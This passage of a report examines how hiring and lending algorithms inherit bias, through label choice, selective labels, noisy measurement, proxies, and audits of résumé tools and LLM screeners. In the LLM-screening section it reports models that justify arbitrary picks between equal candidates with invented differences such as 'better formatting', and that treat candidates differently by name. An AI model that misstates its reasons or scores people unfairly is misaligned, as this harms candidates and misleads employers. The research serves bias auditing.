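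The learner, however, averages over all the managers in the file, which removes any bias they do not share. Suppose half of them promoted 75% of good employees in A and 45% in B, while the other half did the reverse. If both halves judged equal numbers of people, and no input reveals who judged whom, every good employee gets a score of 0.6. All good candidates then pass a cut-off of 0.5, although each manager was as biased as before.

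Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how much averaging helps. If the biases of k judges each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average bias is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Only the second term shrinks as the number of judges grows. Averaging the scores of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging those of 1.1 independent judges would, while random error falls to 29% of one judge's. A file compiled from hundreds of managers with similar backgrounds may therefore produce very consistent scores that are almost as biased as a single manager's.

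Arbuzov's catalogue of known patterns includes "bootstrapping", in which a model of a person's judgements outperforms that person because it is more consistent, leaving out their random variation. An employer that compares such a model with its own managers could see a real improvement and overlook the bias that the model shares with them.

### Outcomes known only for accepted people

A lender can train its model on events, such as whether borrowers repaid, instead of on opinions. But it learns this only about people it lent to, just as an employer learns how well people work only after hiring them. This gap in the data is called "selective labels".

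Suppose applicants from groups A and B have files that look the same. In each group, half have extra savings, which the file does not record. Those with the savings repay 95% of the time and those without repay 75% of the time, so 85% of each group would repay. Loan officers accepted everyone from A, but accepted people from B only if they could show the extra savings. In the bank's records, 85% of A borrowers and 95% of B borrowers therefore repaid. A model that learned perfectly from these records would give A applicants a score of 0.85, which is right. It would give B applicants 0.95, which is ten percentage points too high, so the error favours the group that officers had judged more strictly.

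The error costs money once the model replaces the officers. The lender described earlier loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it uses a cut-off of 0.9. It would turn down everyone in A and accept everyone in B. If the profit on a repaid loan is 1, it would expect to earn 50 on every hundred B loans (95 − 5 × 9) but would actually lose 50 (85 − 15 × 9), because half of its new borrowers have no savings.

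Rambachan and Roth call this pattern "bias reversal". The average outcome among accepted people with a given file equals the average for all applicants with that file, plus whatever advantage the accepted ones had in facts that only the officer saw. For B, that is 0.85 + 0.10. A higher bar for a group increases this advantage, so the model favours the group more. The result depends on the label, and it can change for the same applicants when the developers train the model in other ways.

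| Label | People in the training data | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Accepted applicants | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| The officer's decision | All applicants | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Repayment, counting rejected people as defaulters | All applicants | 0.85 | 0.475 |
| True repayment rate | All applicants | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Rambachan and Roth checked these patterns on New York police records of street stops from 2008 to 2013, where the outcome is whether a search found contraband. They withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and simulated different degrees of bias against African Americans. A biased officer searches more African Americans on weaker grounds, so those searches find contraband less often. As the simulated bias grew, the model that predicted search results put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models with the other two kinds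 of label put more there.

Bias reversal requires that what the officers saw predicts repayment. If they had rejected half of B at random, the accepted half would have repaid at 85% and the score would be right. The outcome must also be measured fairly. In hiring, the outcome is often a supervisor's rating. A higher hiring bar for B raises B's score, while harsh ratings afterwards lower it, and we cannot tell from the file which effect is larger.

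The model also needs some accepted applicants to learn from. If officers rejected everyone in group B, it could only guess about them from group A's records. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a firm that trains on the outcomes of accepted applicants with one that trains on the human decisions. Training on outcomes earns more until prejudice passes a certain level, after which training on decisions earns more.

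The repayment figures that make the model inaccurate can also help reveal bias in the officers' decisions. If accepted B borrowers repay more often than accepted A borrowers, officers may have held B applicants to a higher standard. The economist Gary Becker's outcome test is based on this idea. Arbuzov cites a finding from early-stage investment that, among the start-ups one male investor showed interest in, those led by women did better. But such a gap proves bias only under further assumptions, since it can also arise when the groups differ in average quality.

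A lender has less to worry about if its past decisions depended only on facts in the file. Among people with identical files, those it accepted are then no different from those it rejected, so a perfect learner would predict correctly for any kind of file that the lender sometimes accepted. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how lenders lose this property. Staff may reject an applicant because of a County Court Judgment (a British court order to pay a debt) that is not among the model's inputs. New privacy rules may also stop a lender from using an input that its older decisions relied on. Lenders can seldom tell whether their data are missing at random, because they have no record of the missing facts.

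Even when the scores are right, accepted borrowers make a poor test set, since the lender chose them for looking safe. Kozodoi and colleagues used a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random to show that testing on accepted clients alone gives misleading results. In their experiments, guessing the missing outcomes of rejected applicants improved the models only modestly. Correcting the tests helped more, and they estimate that using corrected tests to set acceptance rates would raise profit by about 8%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that evaluations on approved applicants misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for everyone who applies.

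Without further assumptions, the bank's records give only a range for B's true repayment rate. The accepted half of B repaid at 95%, but the bank knows nothing about the other half, so the true rate could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains ranges when the decision-maker saw facts that the file omits. To get single figures, it has to assume that the data are missing at random and that every kind of applicant had some chance of both acceptance and rejection.

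Random assignment can supply some of the missing evidence. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied bail in New York City, where courts assign defendants to judges almost at random. If one judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show what share of all defendants miss a court date or are arrested again before trial. No judge is that lenient, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the judges with the highest release rates. They suggest that the same method could work for lending, where it would require a bank that assigns applicants more or less at random to loan officers who differ in leniency.

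A decision can also change the outcome instead of just hiding it. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment programme that raises a patient's medical costs while improving their health. In lending, a high interest rate might push a borrower into default. The default record would then partly reflect the bank's earlier terms, and even a model that learned from it perfectly would attribute the effect of those terms to the borrower.

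### One group measured less precisely

Although random noise in a label averages out over many cases, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed, noise in an input does not, because each applicant has only one file. This becomes a fairness problem when one group's files are noisier. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) mentions credit histories that past discrimination has left incomplete. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) gives a statistical reason, which is that an organisation that has selected few people from a minority has less data for judging the next applicant from that group.

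Suppose that quality has mean 0 and variance 1 in two groups, and that a test measures it with a noise variance of 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. The formula for selecting on a noisy measure gives someone who scores m an expected quality of m × 1/(1 + 1) in the first group and m × 1/(1 + 3) in the second. A score of 2 implies an expected quality of 1 in the first group but only 0.5 in the second. A perfect learner that knows the groups makes this correction, and the employer's choice of rule then determines who benefits.

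| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected quality at a test score of 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share who pass if the employer requires a test score of 2 | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Share who pass if the employer requires an expected quality of 1 | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Chance that a candidate with a true quality of 2 passes the expected-quality rule | 50% | 12% |

An employer that uses raw scores hires twice as many people from the noisily measured group as from the precisely measured one, because noise produces more extreme scores, and many of those hires are worse than they look. If it uses the perfect learner's corrected scores, it hires more than three times as many from the precisely measured group, although the two groups are equally good. A candidate in the noisily measured group then needs a test score of 4 instead of 2.

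The corrected scores are accurate on average in both groups, so people with an expected quality of 1 have an average quality of 1. The employer cannot do better with the information it has. But strong candidates in the noisily measured group lose out, because the learner has to treat their high results as probably lucky. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which requires unequal information but no prejudice. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) traces the theory to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow.

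The disadvantage depends on how selective the employer is. According to the same paper, a decision-maker who corrects for noise under-represents the noisily measured group when choosing fewer than half the candidates, and over-represents it when choosing more than half. If the employer rejected only people with an expected quality below −1, 97.7% of the noisily measured group would pass, compared with 92.1% of the other group, because noise also makes a low score weaker evidence of low quality. Employers filling competitive jobs usually choose fewer than half the candidates.

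Hiding the group from the learner does not solve this. If the groups were the same size, the learner would give everyone with a test score of 2 an expected quality of about 0.73, which is too low for one group and too high for the other. More records of the same kind would not help either. The employer would need a better test for the second group, or more than one test result for each candidate.

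### Inputs that reveal the group

The health-care algorithm had no data on race, but its scores still disadvantaged Black patients. Autor explains that label bias can persist after race is removed from the data if the remaining inputs predict it. A postcode or the name of a college, for example, may be a stand-in for race.

In the promotion example, suppose that the developers delete the group column but keep an input that identifies the group correctly 90% of the time. Of the 400 good employees in each group, it places 360 correctly and 40 in the other group. The 400 good people whom it marks as A consist of 360 from A, promoted at a rate of 75%, and 40 from B, promoted at 45%. The perfect learner's scores are therefore

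- marked A: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.72
- marked B: 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.48.

When the company applies these scores to similar candidates with a cut-off of 0.5, it still rejects 360 of the 400 good candidates in B. Deleting the column lets the other 40 pass, but 40 good candidates in A now fail because the input marks them as B. The managers had passed over 220 good people in B, far fewer than the 360 rejected using the model.

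A less accurate stand-in would do less damage here. If it is right less than 83% of the time, the score for candidates it marks as B rises above 0.5 and all the good candidates pass. But several weak stand-ins can cause harm in combination. Three that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would each be harmless alone at this cut-off. Used together, all three point to B for 51% of the good candidates in B, who get a score of about 0.45 and fail. Checking each stand-in separately would miss this. Where places are limited, any difference in scores matters. With 400 places and one stand-in that is right only 60% of the time, 240 places would go to A and 160 to B.

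Deletion works if, among equally good people, the remaining inputs carry no information about group. The learner then has no way to tell good employees in A from those in B, gives them all the overall rate of 0.6, and passes them all. Arnold and colleagues derive a more general condition for scores that are weighted sums of inputs. Let β_k be the weight on input k, and Γ_k the average difference in that input between two groups among people with the same true outcome. The difference in score between equally deserving members of the two groups is

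Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γ_Kβ_K.

If candidates in B average one fewer internship than equally good candidates in A, and each internship adds 0.05 to the score, this input lowers their average score by 0.05 relative to those candidates in A. The total is zero if every Γ is zero. It could also be zero if the terms cancel, though Arnold and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice.

The condition compares people with the same outcome, so an input may be correlated with group membership and still be harmless. If 50% of group A and 40% of group B were good workers, a work test that depended only on being a good worker would have different group averages, but equally good workers would get the same results. Removing each input's entire correlation with race, a common adjustment, therefore generally fails to give equally good people equal scores.

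In the New York bail data, Arnold and colleagues found that every input they examined differed between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. A conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential. When Arnold and colleagues removed these differences from the inputs and corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, the gap disappeared and the squared error fell by 12.1%. In an earlier paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), they tested an algorithm trained without race. It recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

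The bail case shows that biased inputs can disadvantage a group even when the label is sound. If the police arrest Black people more readily, a past conviction is weaker evidence about a Black defendant. A perfect learner given each defendant's race would give a Black defendant's conviction less weight. Without that information, it must treat all convictions alike, so removing race from the data can make the disadvantage worse. Rambachan and Roth likewise conclude that allowing an algorithm to use race may sometimes reduce discrimination.

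Deleting the group column can also spread an error across groups instead of removing it. In the loan example, a model trained without that column or any proxy for it would average over all accepted borrowers and give everyone a score of 0.88, which is 0.03 too high for both groups.

### Whether the data or the algorithm is biased

In June 2020 an image spread on Twitter showing that software for sharpening blurred photographs had turned Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The developers had trained the software mainly on pictures of white people, and LeCun wrote that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. His comments led to a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. Stinson (2022) uses the dispute in *Fuck the Algorithm*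 to ask whether an algorithm itself can be biased.

People disagree about whether algorithms can be biased partly because they use the word "algorithm" differently. Calling a piece of mathematics biased sounds absurd, but so does denying that a whole system at work in a company or court can be biased. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task, and argues that such rules can be biased for one task and fair for another. Alphabetical order is fair for dividing people among registration desks at a conference. In the 2020–21 school year, however, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes, then fell behind in hiring teachers. Classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names contained no mistakes, so correcting the data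 could not have fixed the problem.

LeCun's view fits some of the evidence well. A perfect learner adds no errors of its own. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm removed most of the measured bias by changing only the label, which Obermeyer and colleagues describe as changing the data.

But the cost records were accurate. The developers introduced the fault when they defined the problem and chose costs to represent need. In the loan example, the same applications and decisions gave group B a score of 0.95, 0.50 or 0.475 depending on what the developers asked the model to predict, which makes it even harder to blame the data alone. In the promotion example, the cut-off widened the gap that the managers had left in the data. When scores are noisier for one group than the other, the employer's choice between raw and corrected scores determines which group is over-represented. "The data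 are biased" is a fair description of a promotion file that records prejudice, but a poor one of a system whose designers used accurate records for the wrong purpose.

Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is from who is responsible for it. Finding the bias in a dataset does not show whether the people who collected or chose the data were careless.

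## Evidence from hiring

### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

Amazon built the best-known hiring system accused of learning bias from old records, and dropped it before the public had heard of it. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

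From 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location. The models learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. They tracked some 50,000 terms and rated each applicant from one to five stars. By 2015 the company realised that its scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

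Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but this could not guarantee neutral scores because thousands of other terms could still act as proxies for sex. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, both because of the bias and because the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Dastin's sources described the results as almost random.

Dastin doesn't say what label the models learned to predict, so the cause of the bias is hard to establish. Dastin points to the large majority of men among the applicants, but that alone would not produce a penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, and Amazon hired 10% of each. The average label would be the same for both sexes, which would give a model that predicts hiring no basis for marking down "women's". The model would learn a penalty if recruiters had hired women less often than men with similar résumés,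 because the label would then record a biased judgement. It would also learn one if the developers had scored applicants by their resemblance to the 100 people hired, 90 of them men. In that case, the fault would lie in the outcome the developers chose.

The tool's effect on applicants is also unclear. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) called it a trial project. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Neither report compares the tool's choices with those recruiters would have made without it. The case therefore shows how a model can pick up stand-ins for sex, but not whether women did worse because of the tool.

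### Matched applications and the human baseline

A correspondence audit measures bias more cleanly. Researchers send employers invented applications that are equivalent except for a name or another sign of identity, then count the replies. Because they assign these at random, a difference in reply rates must come from how employers respond to them.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) report the largest such audit in the United States. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's largest companies. Each job received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Employers contacted 24% of all applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the rate for Black applicants. Graduation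 dates that implied an age over 40 lowered the chance by 0.6 points.

The racial gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Men and women had equal chances on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women; the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies. The gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran a company's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

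These results suggest that a model trained to predict callbacks from the pooled records of all 108 companies would learn almost no preference between men and women, because the companies' biases cancel out. A model trained on a single company's records would learn that company's preference. Pooling would not remove the racial gap, since the data are consistent with every company favouring white names at least slightly.

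An audit of this kind detects only bias that depends on the detail it changes. A model that is not given names would pass a name audit even if it marked down graduates of women's colleges, as Amazon's models did.

### Name audits of language models

Researchers can easily run the same test on an LLM because they don't need real employers to reply. In the study described earlier, Gao and colleagues showed each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings. To compare men and women, they used 48,048 pairs and thirteen of the models. The table gives the percentage-point gap in the share of candidates advanced for six of the models.

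| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | Not significant |
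| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Not significant | Not significant |

Of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, including the one for Gemini-2.5-flash, are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model to favour men significantly. Gao and colleagues describe its racial gap as larger than the human one, citing an adjusted human figure of 1.6 points. However, the model's gap is almost identical to Kline and colleagues' main estimate of 2.1 points.

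The average gap understates how often a name affects the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates in a pair different answers in 3,643 cases, about 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names. An employer that looked only at the net gap would miss roughly 2,900 other pairs in which the name changed the answer.

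This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that hiring systems simply reproduce history. All the models learned from large amounts of human writing, and nothing suggests that American employers' preference for white names reversed between 2023 and 2024. The claim fits a model trained on an employer's own decisions better than an LLM screener that works from a prompt, because only the first is trained in a way that ties its scores to those decisions.

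Gao and colleagues favour a more plausible explanation, post-training, but their audit did not vary the training and so could not confirm it. The gaps for race and gender tended to move together across models, as they would if one correction affected both. But release date explains only part of the pattern. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model that Meta released four months later, had almost none.

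Any correction may also have been narrow. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. In separate prompts, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they usually rated women as better qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries, and the largest was 11 cents, when Mistral was hiring for consulting jobs.

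Post-training may have changed the answers developers were most likely to check, such as whether to hire someone, and left older associations in place elsewhere. Gerszberg and colleagues likewise suggest that the models may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias, though they did not vary the training either. They also tried adding a request for reasons or a statement about diversity and fairness to the prompt. Neither reliably reduced the differences, but asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. An employer that asks for reasons to make decisions easier to review could therefore make its screening much stricter.

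### Why other audits find different patterns

VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports a large experiment in which leading LLMs favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Gao and colleagues could have missed such a pattern, because they measured the racial gap for men and women combined. If a model favoured Black women over white women by 5 points and white men over Black men by 3, an audit with equal numbers in all four groups would record a 1-point gap in favour of Black applicants.

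Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found the older pattern of bias, against women and non-white candidates. They had six models small enough to run on an ordinary computer rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this effect. To test for racial bias, they wrote two versions of each advertisement, one that stressed equal opportunity and one with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The second version lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The effects were between 0.65 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the two sets of scores don't overlap.

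Three features of this design probably explain much of the contrast with Gao and colleagues' results. Kitahara and Yamaguchi told the models each candidate's sex or race outright, and in a follow-up test they identified that label as the main cause of the bias. They also wrote the advertisements to provoke a reaction, and most of the models Gao and colleagues audited were larger. The gender result has a further weakness, because the job titles changed along with the wording. The competitive language appeared in an advertisement for a "Senior Sales Strategist" and the cooperative language in one for a "Patient Care Coordinator", so the models may have reacted to the occupation. The race experiment kept the titles the same.

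In a third audit, *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found that names made no significant difference to scores on average. They tested four recent open-weight models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding surnames that either did or did not belong to castes and tribes with constitutional protection. Some individual scores still differed sharply, as when one model gave the same IT résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But such pairs are weak evidence of bias against a group, because Roy and colleagues picked them out afterwards from a very large number of scores, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

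The same audit shows that results also depend on whether researchers ask for a score or a yes-or-no answer. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. A yes-or-no audit, such as the one by Gao and colleagues, can detect the effect of a name only on candidates near the model's threshold for shortlisting. The measured gaps therefore depend partly on how strong the invented candidates are.

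### Whether language models pick the better candidate

A screener could treat every group alike and still choose badly. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the better candidate in pairs of résumés written so that one was clearly more qualified. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they wrote a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing required ones. Nine models had to choose the better candidate in each pair or declare a tie.

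When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chose the better one at least 98% of the time. When they differed by one, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87% to 93% of pairs and GPT-5 in 83% to 90%, depending on which model had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B was right in only 44% to 50%. For the median model, 93% of errors were unjustified ties. An employer could catch these by sending ties to a recruiter, but not if it forces the model to choose. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in about two thirds of its errors.

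These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones did better, so current models may well score higher. However, accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real résumés, which were anonymised and came from a Reddit forum.

Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates, where the right answer was a tie. Several models often chose someone anyway, and some justified the choice with a nonexistent difference, such as "better formatting". When the résumés indicated race and sex explicitly, for example through an award from a professional association, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of cases and candidates from the other groups in 24% on average. When a tie was not allowed, most models chose white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Castleman and colleagues suggest that post-training against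 bias has gone too far in some models, which they call "over-alignment". The direction of the bias matches what Gao and colleagues found, but neither study proves its cause.

The order in which a model sees two résumés can affect its choice more than the candidates' names do. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested were more likely to choose the stronger candidate when that candidate came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. An employer could show the model each pair in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, but this would double the cost of running the model.

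These tests count a candidate as better if they have more of the qualifications in the job advertisement. The tests therefore measure whether an LLM can apply an employer's stated criteria. Those criteria are only a proxy for good work, so an LLM could score 100% and still recommend people who do the job poorly.

Employers often respond to such problems by leaving the final decision to a person. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They had 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI systems that favoured certain races. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi's summary, participants followed even moderately biased advice up to 90% of the time. Doctors similarly corrected little of the bias in the health-care algorithm.

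### A model that improved on its training data

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment that provides the strongest evidence in favour of hiring algorithms. A large company trained a model on several hundred thousand applications for software engineering jobs, received over four years. The label was 1 if the applicant had received an offer and 0 otherwise, so applicants whom recruiters had never interviewed counted as failures. The developers did not correct for this, so one might expect the model to repeat the recruiters' preferences.

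The company then ran a randomised test among applicants to whom the model gave at least a 10% chance of an offer. It interviewed some of them regardless of the recruiters' view, and neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment. Candidates whom only the model would have picked were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom the recruiters would also have picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive once hired. The model brought in more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

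Cowgill explains this result by the recruiters' inconsistency. In a simplified version of the argument, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two types of candidate to interview. The better type passes with probability p₁ and the weaker with probability p₀. Because of bias, the recruiter picks the better type only a share q of the time, where q is less than one half. The average labels in the data are then q × p₁ for the better type and (1 − q) × p₀ for the weaker, and the model ranks the better type first when

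q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀, that is, when q > p₀/(p₀ + p₁).

If the better type passes 60% of interviews and the weaker type 30%, the model corrects the recruiter's preference for the weaker type only when q, the probability that the recruiter picks the better type, is above one third. When q is 40%, the average labels are 0.24 for the better type and 0.18 for the weaker, so the model favours the better type. When q is 30%, the labels are 0.18 and 0.21, and the model repeats the recruiter's preference. A recruiter who always followed that preference would never interview the better type, so the data would contain no evidence of that type's ability.

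The model reduces the bias in this example without removing it. The better type is twice as likely to pass, but its average label is only a third higher. Cowgill proves that the bias disappears only if recruiters choose at random, which no employer would want. The correction also requires interview results to reflect quality. If developers had used the recruiters' choices alone as the label, the averages would be q and 1 − q, and the model would always prefer the weaker type. Biased interviewers cause a similar problem. If they recorded each success by the better type at only 60% of its true value, that type's average label at q = 40% would fall from 0.24 to 0.144, below the weaker type's 0.18.

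Cowgill also found that the weight a model puts on a trait may be a poor guide to whether people with that trait gain from the model. A model may penalise inexperienced applicants and still help them if recruiters had penalised them more. The Amazon tool's penalty on "women's" therefore does not prove that women would have done better without the tool.

Cowgill's experiment covered one job at one location of one company. The company wanted to hire every qualified engineer it could find, so the candidates the model picked did not take places from anyone else. If the number of places were fixed, any bias left in the ranking would do more damage.

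### AI scoring of recorded interviews

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested AI at the interview stage. They advertised programming, web design and content creation jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They assigned applicants at random to a recorded interview with no interviewer present, a live interview on Zoom, or a control group who only had to confirm their interest. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters each scored the 1,019 recorded interviews in the main sample.

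The AI tool ranked women and applicants from under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic people, higher than the recruiters did. Men made up 59% of those interviewed and 63% of the recruiters' top quarter, but 48% of the AI's. Minority applicants made up about 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and about 37% of the AI's.

To compare how informative the AI and recruiter scores were, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9.5-percentage-point higher chance of having a new job or role. The AI scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' scores, which were only weakly linked to later success. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced how recruiters scored later ones.

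Developers also trained this tool on opinions, using more than 125,000 interviews that were each rated by two or three experts. Pooling so many ratings removes much of the individual raters' inconsistency, which may explain part of the tool's advantage over recruiters working alone. The tool also read only transcripts, while the recruiters heard the applicants or watched them on video. This would reduce any bias triggered by a voice or face, although what applicants say can still reveal something about their background.

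Finding a new job is a reasonable sign of quality, but it is another proxy because it depends on other employers' decisions. Many large companies use the same interview platform. If some of them hired with the help of the same tool, its scores would partly predict decisions that the tool had influenced. Avery and colleagues did not measure whether this happened or how well people performed in their new jobs.

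The interview format also led many applicants to drop out. In the control group 85% of applicants continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview and 40% of those invited to a recorded one. Among applicants with a degree, 41% completed the recorded interview, while 87% of those in the control group continued. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. Telling applicants that AI would do the scoring made little difference, so most of the drop-out came from the recording. In a separate survey experiment, people considered recorded interviews less fair than live ones and expected more competition. An employer could avoid the drop-out caused by recording by keeping live interviews and using AI only to score the transcripts, though Avery and colleagues did not test that combination on a large scale.

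### Which flaws the evidence supports

The hiring evidence covers the five flaws in labels and data very unevenly.

| Flaw | Evidence from hiring |
|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | No clear case, though it could explain Amazon's tool |
| Label that records a biased judgement | Kline and colleagues measure the bias that callback records would contain. Cowgill and Avery and colleagues show that models trained partly or wholly on opinions can still do better than recruiters |
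| Outcomes known only for accepted people | Present in Cowgill's training data, but partly offset by recruiters' inconsistency |
| One group measured less precisely | None of these studies isolates it |
| Inputs that reveal the group | Amazon's tool, as Dastin describes it, and names in the audits of LLMs |

The second row gives only limited support to the usual account of biased hiring software. Bias in employers' decisions is well established, and a model trained only on those decisions would probably learn it. But in both field experiments, the systems produced a more diverse group of candidates than the recruiters did. However, employers and vendors choose which systems researchers can study, and they have little reason to offer their worst ones.

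The LLM audits fit the table less well. A name is an input that reveals the group, but the models had no employer's label, so the direction of the bias came from their training and perhaps from the prompt. An employer cannot check either of these by inspecting its own hiring records. Ties between unequal candidates and sensitivity to the order of résumés match none of the five flaws, since both can occur even when the prompt states exactly what the employer wants.

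## Evidence from lending

Lending models are easier to check against their goal than hiring models, because lenders have repayment records. However, the most quoted figures on lending are approval and refusal rates, which do not show whether any applicant was misjudged. In 2023, American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to federal figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Prejudice or a faulty model could produce this gap, but so could accurate judgements of applicants whose finances differ.

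### Omitted variables and inframarginality

Public data leave out much of what the lender knew, which makes it hard to compare applicants with similar finances. The records American lenders publish under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) include income and loan size but no credit scores, so two applicants can look the same even if one has a score of 790 and the other 640. If low scores are more common in one group, the comparison will show a gap even if every lender treated equal applicants equally. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

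Using better data, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that observable risk factors explain most of the gap in refusals between minority and white applicants, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. They also had the recommendations of the race-blind underwriting software that mortgage lenders use, which showed that risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of the remaining gap.

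Adding controls can hide bias when an algorithm makes the decisions. If a model does not use race, two applicants with the same inputs get the same score. An auditor who controls for every input will therefore find that race has no effect, even if the model badly misjudges one group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* and also explain why default rates are a poor substitute.

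Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk exactly and lends to everyone whose risk of default is below 10%.

| Risk of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
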